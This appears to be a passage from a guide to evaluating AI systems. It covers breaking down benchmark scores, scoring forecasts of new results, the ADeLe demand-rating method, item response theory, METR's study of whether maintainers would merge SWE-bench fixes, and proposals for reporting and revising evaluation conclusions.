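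Each score must also respond to a different fault. Guo tested a common measure of "faithfulness", which is meant to measure whether an answer sticks to the documents. Its average fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when Guo made the retrieval worse, and to 0.74 when a weaker model wrote the answers. Someone who saw only the drop could not have told which change caused it.

In Guo's first user study, 24 practitioners diagnosed a system with two planted faults: it retrieved outdated information, and it wrote claims that the documents did not support. With combined measures, 12.5% found both faults, and 75% proposed repairing the writing first. With separate measures for each stage, 87.5% found both. But everyone saw the combined measures first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same problem twice.

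The second study avoided this by assigning 32 people at random to three groups.

| Measures shown | People | Found both faults | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 11 | 3 (27%) | 6% to 61% |
| Separate | 11 | 9 (82%) | 48% to 98% |
| None | 10 | 4 (40%) | 12% to 74% |

The difference between combined and separate measures is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Guo reports a p-value of 0.012 from Fisher's exact test, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons, but recalculating the two-sided test from the counts in the table gives about 0.030, which is above it. Both studies also used one system with the same two faults, and separate measures might help less with a fault that affects several stages. People with combined measures did worse than those with none, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance.

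### When an average is enough

Averages have advantages. The invented system's overall score has a margin of error of less than 2 points, compared with 7 for word problems alone. When two systems answer the same items, the average also ranks them without the risk of Simpson's paradox, and items that are hard for both affect both scores. Similarly, according to METR's notes, comparisons between models' time horizons are somewhat less uncertain than the individual estimates.

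Adding detail to a summary can make its predictions worse. METR's March analysis compared several methods for predicting results on families of tasks that it had left out of the calculation. The most accurate method used the same slope β for every model, so that only the horizon differed. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. The analysis shows that about 230 tasks were too few to estimate the differences in slope usefully, but not that all models have the same slope.

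Guo accepts that one score can be enough to decide whether to release a system, even if it can't show what to repair. A single score is adequate when the test has the same mix of items as the intended work and mistakes are about equally serious on every kind of item. Similarly, a general index may rank systems well without showing where each one fails. A developer with 20 versions of a model can use their averages on the same items to choose the best two, then spend the remaining budget testing those two on enough word problems to see whether either can calculate the price of an order.

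## Testing a belief by predicting new results

Breaking down the invented system's score gave the evaluator a better belief, that the system gets 95% on algebra and 45% on word problems rather than 85% on everything. But the evaluator found this pattern in the same 1,000 answers that now support it. Someone who memorised all 1,000 grades would fit them perfectly and still be unable to predict the next one. A fairer test is whether the belief predicts results that weren't used to form it.

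People make such predictions all the time, as when they see one right answer and expect another, but they rarely write them down and check them. To do so, an evaluator can

1. choose new tasks that resemble the intended work and whose results nobody has seen,
2. record a probability of success for each task before running it,
3. run the system under the conditions named in the claim,
4. score the forecasts, and
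5. compare that score with the score of a simple baseline.

It helps if somebody else chooses the tasks, since an evaluator may unknowingly pick ones that suit their belief.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, described earlier as a measure of calibration, can score any forecast of success or failure:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the forecast for task *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who forecasts 50% for every task scores 0.25.

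Suppose the new test has the wholesaler's mix of 20% algebra and 80% word problems, so the system gets 55% of the items right. An evaluator who says 85% for every item scores 0.15² = 0.0225 on each right answer and 0.85² = 0.7225 on each wrong one. Their expected score is

0.55 · 0.0225 + 0.45 · 0.7225 ≈ 0.34

An evaluator who says 95% for algebra and 45% for word problems expects 0.0475 on the algebra and 0.2475 on the word problems:

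0.2 · 0.0475 + 0.8 · 0.2475 ≈ 0.21

| Forecast | Expected score on the old mix | Expected score on the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| 85% for everything | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 95% for algebra, 45% for word problems | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the old mix, the evaluator who uses one rate easily beats someone who knows nothing about the system and always says 50%, so the evaluator might conclude that the belief is sound. On the new mix, the same evaluator does worse than that person. A new test is therefore most useful when competing beliefs lead to different predictions about its results.

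The better evaluator's score of 0.21 is not much lower than 0.25, although both of their rates are exactly right. If the true chance of success is p, a forecast f has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second part measures the error in the belief. The first part is the uncertainty that remains when the evaluator knows that a system solves 45% of word problems but doesn't know which ones. To reduce it, the evaluator would have to learn what separates the word problems the system solves from those it fails.

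The test also needs enough items. With 100 new items, the better evaluator's expected lead is 0.13, give or take 0.07. With 20 items, the margin grows to 0.16, so chance could hide the lead.

### Rating what each item demands

Two rates don't help with a question about contract law. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is a method for predicting success on almost any text question from what the question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, describes the method.

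The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, each with a scale from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need. For example, an item with ten easy additions that must all be right requires no more quantitative reasoning than one addition, but has a higher volume. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

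Level 0 means that the item doesn't require the ability at all. Difficulty rises steeply at higher levels. At level 3, a group should need about 1,000 people for there to be a more than 95% chance that at least one of them would succeed.

Rating thousands of items by hand would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

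Before any system has taken a benchmark, the ratings show what it measures. A good test of an ability should contain items at many levels of that ability and require little of any other. Many benchmarks failed to meet one of these requirements. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable competence in most of the other rated abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of levels that they could hardly separate stronger systems from weaker ones.

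In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 of the benchmarks claim to measure with those they actually measure. The overlap was 40% at best, and nine had no overlap. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a benchmark can require an ability in every item and still measure it poorly if all the items require about the same level.

These differences can explain some contradictory headlines about whether AI can reason. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

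### From answers to an ability profile

The researchers tested 15 models, from small early ones to OpenAI's o1. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they sorted the items by how much of that knowledge each required and calculated the model's success rate at each level. They left out items that required more of anything else than of this knowledge, since a model might fail those for another reason. Then they fitted a falling S-shaped curve, called a characteristic curve, to the success rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

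For the largest Llama model, the natural science curve was based on 3,785 items and gave an ability of 4.3, so the model should solve about half of the items at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its average on these items was 62%. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower the average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and so the ability, would stay the same.

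Repeating this for all 18 dimensions gives an ability profile. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding people's beliefs and intentions. The last result comes from only about 300 items.

Abilities above 5 need particular caution because the data stop at level 5. To fit each curve, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the total weight. An ability of 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The profile also depends partly on the choice of items, because common combinations of demands affect which items remain on each curve.

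### One item against one profile

The preprint gives an example with four abilities, which we can label to fit the wholesaler. Suppose a system with the abilities below receives a long, confusing email asking for a simple total.

| | Ability | Demand | Difference | σ(difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product knowledge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Reading | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Calculation | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
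| Logic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The system will probably fail because the email requires more reading ability than the system has, and its strength in calculation doesn't make up for that. The profile also suggests a remedy: having customers fill in a form that is easier for the system to read.

Turning the comparison into a probability is harder. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tries a simple formula. It converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1 with the curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and then averages these numbers. One version uses the geometric mean, which for these four abilities is

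(0.73 · 0.12 · 0.95 · 0.88)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52

This leaves out the chance of guessing, which the full formula includes. A forecast of 52% is far too high if the system can't understand the email. The problem gets worse with more abilities. If 17 others each had a value of 0.9, the single 0.12 would lower the forecast only to about 80%. In the researchers' tests, the formula ranked items fairly well, but its probabilities were poor.

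They therefore trained a separate predictor for each model, using a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each predictor's only inputs are the 19 numbers for an item. It can learn from the model's past results that, for instance, one large shortfall usually makes the model fail the item.

### How well the predictor did

The researchers compared it with two others that work from the wording of the question. One uses a numerical summary of the words, and the other is a small language model further trained for the job. They reported AUC (higher is better, and guessing gets 0.5) and calibration error (the average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rates, so lower is better). The evaluator who predicts 85% for everything would get an AUC of 0.5 on the new mix, and the one who uses two rates would get 0.66.

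| AUC (calibration error) | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

These averages come from the preprint and give more weight to more accurate models. The *Nature* version has nearly the same values for the demand ratings. The last row matters most to an evaluator facing a new kind of work. In that row, the demand ratings had the clearest lead, and the summary of the words did no better than guessing.

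The predictions got worse especially for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers blame a shortage of very difficult items and gaps in the kinds of training items.

A simpler baseline also did well. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, without rubrics, and trained a predictor on that rating alone. On new benchmarks, the predictor reached an average AUC of 0.70, only 0.05 below the full method. For the largest of the small DeepSeek models in the study, it did about as well as the full method with its 19 numbers. A single rating can't explain why a model fails, but an evaluator who only wants forecasts should try it first.

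Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and was measured on new items from familiar tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of all the items correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time but had an AUC of only 0.5.

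### Doubts about the ratings

The researchers chose the 18 dimensions in advance, drawing on human psychology, animal research and AI, and another team might have divided ability differently. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little as long as someone checks how well it predicts. Two other sets of categories, including a well-known one from education, did predict worse. But good predictions don't show that the names are right. Using only six of the 19 numbers gave almost the same AUC on new benchmarks (0.74) as using all of them, and some dimensions rise and fall together so closely that they are hard to separate in the data. A stronger check would be to change one demand and hold the others fixed. For example, if the wholesaler's system fails because the orders are hard to read, rewriting them in plainer language should help.

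A second doubt is about using a language model as the rater, especially because the rater, GPT-4o, was also one of the models tested. The researchers found little or no link on average between the items GPT-4o rated differently from people and the items it failed. Predictions based on DeepSeek-V3's ratings were about as good. A much smaller Llama model agreed less with people, and its ratings predicted somewhat less well.

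Agreement with people shows that the rater applied the rubrics as intended, but not that the rubrics describe what is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found that human difficulty can be useless for predicting what is hard for ChatGPT. Better evidence for the rubrics is that success fell as demand rose in 17 of the 18 dimensions. The exception was spatial reasoning, where the benchmarks had few demanding items. The ratings also miss differences in wording, so two versions of a question can get the same levels even if the system answers only one of them correctly.

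The method has had little testing on agents that work for hours with tools. Nearly all of its items are text questions with one answer, and the rubrics don't cover images or navigation. An agent's difficulties also depend on its earlier steps, so nobody can identify all of them from the task description. The ADeLe Team says the scales can be extended and has invited others to help. The preprint suggests a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items now at the top of the scale. Until somebody tests extended scales on long tasks, the results for questions are weak evidence about those tasks.

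### Letting the data set the scale

Item response theory, introduced earlier as σ(a·θ − b), takes the opposite approach to difficulty. Nobody reads the items. Software looks at which systems solved which items and estimates the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties together. A common version adds the chance c of guessing right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a·θ − b)

This lets an item be hard for AI even if every person finds it easy, which a rubric might miss. It also helps evaluators shorten a test by choosing the most informative items. But an item that no system has attempted has no difficulty estimate, so the ordinary version can't predict results on new items. An extension from 1973, the linear logistic test model, can, because it calculates difficulty from the item's features:

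b = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where each d is a demand and each w is its weight. It still gives every system a single ability, so it can't express that one system is weak at reading and another at calculation.

Factor analysis can infer several abilities from the scores. The ADeLe Team argues that the abilities it finds depend too much on which systems are in the sample. For example, if every system can read English, reading won't appear as a factor because it explains none of the differences between them, even though a system that couldn't read would fail everything. One study of language models found three factors, and another found one just months later. The team attributes this mostly to changes in the systems and a narrow choice of benchmarks, though Kearns's results show that the scale of the scores can also matter.

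The team makes a similar complaint about Epoch AI's index, which uses item response theory, because adding new systems or benchmarks can shift the scale. ADeLe estimates each system's abilities from that system's answers alone. This requires a large test, and even the shortened version has 6,179 items. An evaluator with 50 results from each of 30 systems would do better with item response theory. Evaluators can judge either method by the Brier score of its forecasts on new tasks.

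### Would a maintainer accept the code?

So far the new results have all come from more test items. A harder check is to predict what happens when people use the model's work. In a real software project, a maintainer has to accept the fix, and passing the tests may not be enough. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified may therefore resolve fewer than 60% of real software issues.

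METR staff first examined this in 2025 by reviewing one model's work on 18 tasks. Of the fixes they reviewed that passed the tests, none was acceptable without further changes. The sample was small, the tasks were large, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a better study. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 proposed fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

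Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is uncertain, since a rate of 68% from 47 fixes has a margin of error of about 13 points.

If maintainers accept half of the fixes that pass the tests, a forecaster who is certain each one will be accepted gets a Brier score of 0.5. That is twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get by forecasting 50% each time.

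The benchmark scores also seemed to rise faster than the acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any fix that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found that many tests in the same benchmark were too strict, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. METR's maintainers checked fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one of them. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

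The maintainers rejected fixes for different reasons. Some fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real failure. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's style. The models didn't get a reviewer's comments and a second attempt, as human developers usually do, and METR thinks that better prompts could solve many of these problems. It therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study shows that passing the tests was a poor predictor of whether a maintainer would accept these models' first attempts, though newer models may do better.

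### What to revise when a prediction fails

A failed prediction doesn't by itself show which part of the belief was wrong. Suppose the evaluator predicts that the invented system will price 45% of the wholesaler's orders correctly, but in the wholesaler's own software it gets only 25 of 100 new orders right. If the true rate were 45%, the system would usually get between 35 and 55 right, so chance probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

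The evaluator can narrow it down by running 100 of the old word problems in the wholesaler's software and sorting the new orders by kind.

| Further result | What to revise |
|---|---|
| The system now solves only about 25 of the old word problems too | The conditions: the software may cut off its answers or leave out instructions |
| It still solves about 45 of the old word problems | The items: the orders may be harder, their grading may be wrong, or the system may have seen the old problems in training |
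| It prices 20 of 50 ordinary orders correctly but only 5 of 50 with discounts | The category: "word problems" combines tasks that need separate rates |

More than one of these explanations can be true. If the old problems still produce the old result, the evaluator should recheck some of the grades and have a few people try both sets, to distinguish the effect of harder orders from that of contamination.

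The same checks apply when a system does better than predicted. If it prices 70 orders correctly, the old test may have had a strict grader, or the wholesaler's software may give the system a useful calculator.

Whatever the evaluator changes, the new belief will fit the 100 orders that prompted the change, so the evaluator needs another set of orders to find out whether the new belief predicts any better.

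## Reporting and revising conclusions

Most of the checks described so far need information that published results usually leave out. A buyer can't reweight a score for their own work without the results for each kind of item, and nobody can audit the grading without the answers. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, proposed four changes in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers to

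1. break results down by the features of items that affect performance, and explain how they combined the parts,
2. design benchmarks around specific capabilities and label each item's features,
3. release every recorded result for each system on each item, and
4. release the items themselves, with their labels.

The first change helps with differences the evaluator already suspects. In one of Burnell and colleagues' examples, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Full item results can also reveal differences nobody thought to look for. In a study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers couldn't easily explain why.

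Such results were rarely available. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. The analysis predates today's language models, but incomplete reporting has continued. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reported a top-10% score for GPT-4 on a simulated bar exam without giving details of the questions it failed. A law firm would need to know whether those questions resembled its own work.

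### What two percentages can hide

Evaluators can also use item results to settle comparisons between systems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

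However, two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. A rival with 93 right answers has an interval from 86% to 97%, which overlaps the first model's. The strength of the evidence for a difference depends on the item results, which the two percentages don't show. Suppose the rival solved all 83 questions that the first model solved and ten more. If the models were equally good, a split that one-sided would happen only about once in 500 tests. If the rival instead solved all 17 questions that the first model failed but failed seven that the first model solved, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 16 tests, which is much weaker evidence.

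*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks. With an average of about 65 responses per item, evaluators can look for items that strong systems fail and weak ones pass, which may indicate a wrong answer key.

### Runs that nobody reports

A complete set of grades can still mislead if it comes from the best of many runs. Suppose a system has a 45% chance of solving each of 200 word problems, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will report about 52% on average. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks independent evaluators to record each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results.

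Readers also need to know how many runs crashed and whether the evaluator counted them as wrong answers. If the software had crashed on 20 of the word problems that the invented system got wrong, leaving those out would have raised its score from 45% to 50%.

They also need a list of the test's known faults, such as those the SWE-bench and FrontierMath audits found, and a clear separation between results and conclusions. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate standards. Researchers should communicate their findings clearly, and the evidence should support the inferences they draw. A report that a model scored 45% on a set of word problems can be clear, but the score doesn't support the conclusion that the model cannot do word problems.

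### Two kinds of card

Two recent proposals put this information into a standard format. They have nearly the same name, and neither is the Evaluation Card that Jo and Wilson suggested.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a short summary card for each model. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives each benchmark a row with the ability, metric, score and prompting method. It also has space for outside risk assessments. The researchers filled in cards for three models from public documents and had to leave many fields blank. They could not tell from Google's documentation, for example, which metric or prompting method was behind Gemini Flash 2.0's benchmark scores.

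The card for OLMo 2, an open model, has two rows labelled "Math", one for the GSM8K benchmark (85.1) and one for the MATH benchmark (32.5). A reader who saw only the first row would conclude something close to "85% in mathematics". But the format separates results only by benchmark, so the invented test would still appear as a single row with a score of 85.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) uses software to collect results that others have published. It files each score under a family of benchmarks, then a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to results on one part of a smaller test called MATH-500. A card would show algebra and word problems separately if somebody had reported them separately.

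The software also warns readers about missing settings, sparse documentation, scores that come only from the developer, and scores that may not be comparable. Technical readers see the details, while others see plain statements such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length. Where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of these settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6% on average.

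Some of their other figures need more caution. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7%). But the software matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a description of their design, so the median benchmark was probably one without a match. The low figure may partly reflect the software's coverage rather than what benchmark makers published. Scores from different organisations differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparable cases, but that threshold does not account for chance variation.

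The second format makes it easier to trace a score to its source, but the first is clearer about what should happen when a reader finds an error. Dhar and colleagues want developers to provide a form for challenging claims, name the team that will respond, and publish deadlines for its decisions. They found no such procedure for any of the three models they examined.

### Guidance from NIST

Evaluators can fill in a card completely and still draw a conclusion that goes too far. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft advises evaluators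 to state uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far.

In February, NIST published AI 800-3, which deals with hidden assumptions in the statistics. It analyses 22 AI models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between test items as well as between AI models. In many cases, this method estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

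### Whether better reports change beliefs

There is little evidence that any of these formats leads readers to more accurate beliefs. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who were generally positive about the cards, and one praised the time they save. But people can like a format and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a systematic study of how people use the cards has yet to be done. Dhar and colleagues also say that the usefulness of their format has not yet been established.

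The closest evidence is Guo's experiment, in which separate measures seemed to help people find a system's faults. But the experiment had few participants, and they were practitioners looking for faults rather than officials reading a summary.

Researchers could test the card directly by randomly assigning readers to see either "85% in mathematics" or the full card, then asking them to predict the system's results on new items. If the card works, the readers who saw it should have a lower Brier score. A third group could see a short version, to find out how much detail readers need.

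### The costs of openness

Publishing test items makes it easier for readers to find errors in the answer key, but the items can then end up in training data. ISED recommends keeping some items private and comparing results on the public and private sets. How many to keep private is still an open question. Developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, so in ISED's view, only keeping a large share private would reduce the risk substantially.

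Evaluators can publish each item's grade and type without its wording. Readers could then separate algebra from word problems but could not check the answer key, so an independent reviewer would need access to the private items.

Confidential data requires similar compromises. The wholesaler can't publish customers' emails, and a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous instructions. In such cases, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, and perhaps giving made-up examples. It recommends different levels of access for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need to know exactly how a safeguard failed.

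Labelling items and cleaning up records also take work. Burnell and colleagues argue that the effort should depend on how much harm a failure could do. They also mention that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. Busy people may not read a long report. A short summary with links to the details addresses this, provided the summary isn't misleading.

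### "85% in mathematics", rewritten

For the invented system, a short report could read:

> Version 2 passed 760 of 800 algebra items (95%, give or take 1.5 points) and 90 of 200 word problems (45%, give or take 7 points). It had one attempt at each item and no calculator. The overall score of 85% applies only to work with four algebra items for every word problem. Two reviewers checked 85 of the word-problem answers and found some right answers marked wrong and some wrong answers marked right. Correcting for these mistakes raises the word-problem score to about 51.5% (plausible range 46% to 57%). Nobody has checked the grading of the algebra items or whether the training data included any of the test items. We do not know whether any runs failed. These results do not show whether the system notices missing information or how well it handles customers' emails. The attached file lists each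 item's type and grade.

Each part gives readers a way to find an error. Someone who discovers the algebra items on a public website can question the 95%, and the wholesaler can see that the 85% was measured on a different mix of work from its own. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the two separate scores.

### When to reopen a conclusion

The report also needs a date, because its conclusions will eventually stop being useful. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from the Box Commons, a little-known organisation, points out that NIST's draft doesn't specify what should trigger a new evaluation. Evaluators can fix this by giving every conclusion a date, a system version and a condition for reopening it.

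The wholesaler's conclusion might be, "Version 2 will price about 45% of orders correctly. We will reopen this conclusion if the developer releases a new version, if the mix of orders changes, or if the system prices fewer than 35 or more than 55 of 100 new orders correctly." The limits come from the earlier calculation of how much the result could vary by chance. The upper limit is there so that the wholesaler would also notice if the system were better than expected.

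If the system got 25 orders right, the evaluator should reconsider the conclusion. The old test scores should stay on record, since the system did get those results on those items, but the evaluator should withdraw the prediction about orders. The revised report should state what changed in the conclusion and why, and say that the cause of the new result is unknown until further checks find it. The evaluator should also tell anyone who used the old prediction, such as a manager who planned staffing around it.

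### How quickly a "cannot" expires

Claims that AI cannot do something can go out of date especially fast. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. A newer system reached 84.6% in February 2026, and a table that OpenAI published in September 2026 listed a score of 95.0%.

The statement "o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025" is still true, but the broader claim "AI systems cannot solve these puzzles", a reasonable summary at the time, was wrong by the following February. A company that had adopted the broader claim in May and planned to review it after a year would have relied on it for three months too long.

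The 95.0% score comes from a developer's own table, so readers should check the test conditions before comparing it with the other two scores. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 has also been unusually fast. We therefore can't use it to estimate how long a typical claim that models "cannot" do something will stay true, though it does show that reviewing such claims once a year can be too infrequent.

### METR's correction

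A conclusion can also change when the system stays the same. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so an estimate of ten hours could now be as low as eight.

Readers had to replace the old figures before comparing models. Suppose one model had an uncorrected estimate of ten hours and a newer one had a corrected estimate of ten hours. If the full 20% cut applied to the first, its horizon would fall to eight hours, and the newer model's would be 25% longer. The horizon given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 predates both this correction and METR's change of tasks in January, so it is not directly comparable with the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's March analysis.

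Anyone who had used the old estimates to predict future progress also had to recalculate the trend. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, starting from a value 20% lower delays every predicted milestone by five to six weeks. The estimated growth rate may also fall, because the correction lowered recent estimates.

Readers who had taken account of the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 could keep their conclusions even if the estimate fell by 20%. But a company that had chosen a model because the model's nine-hour estimate exceeded an eight-hour minimum had to reconsider, since the corrected estimate could be as low as 7.2 hours.
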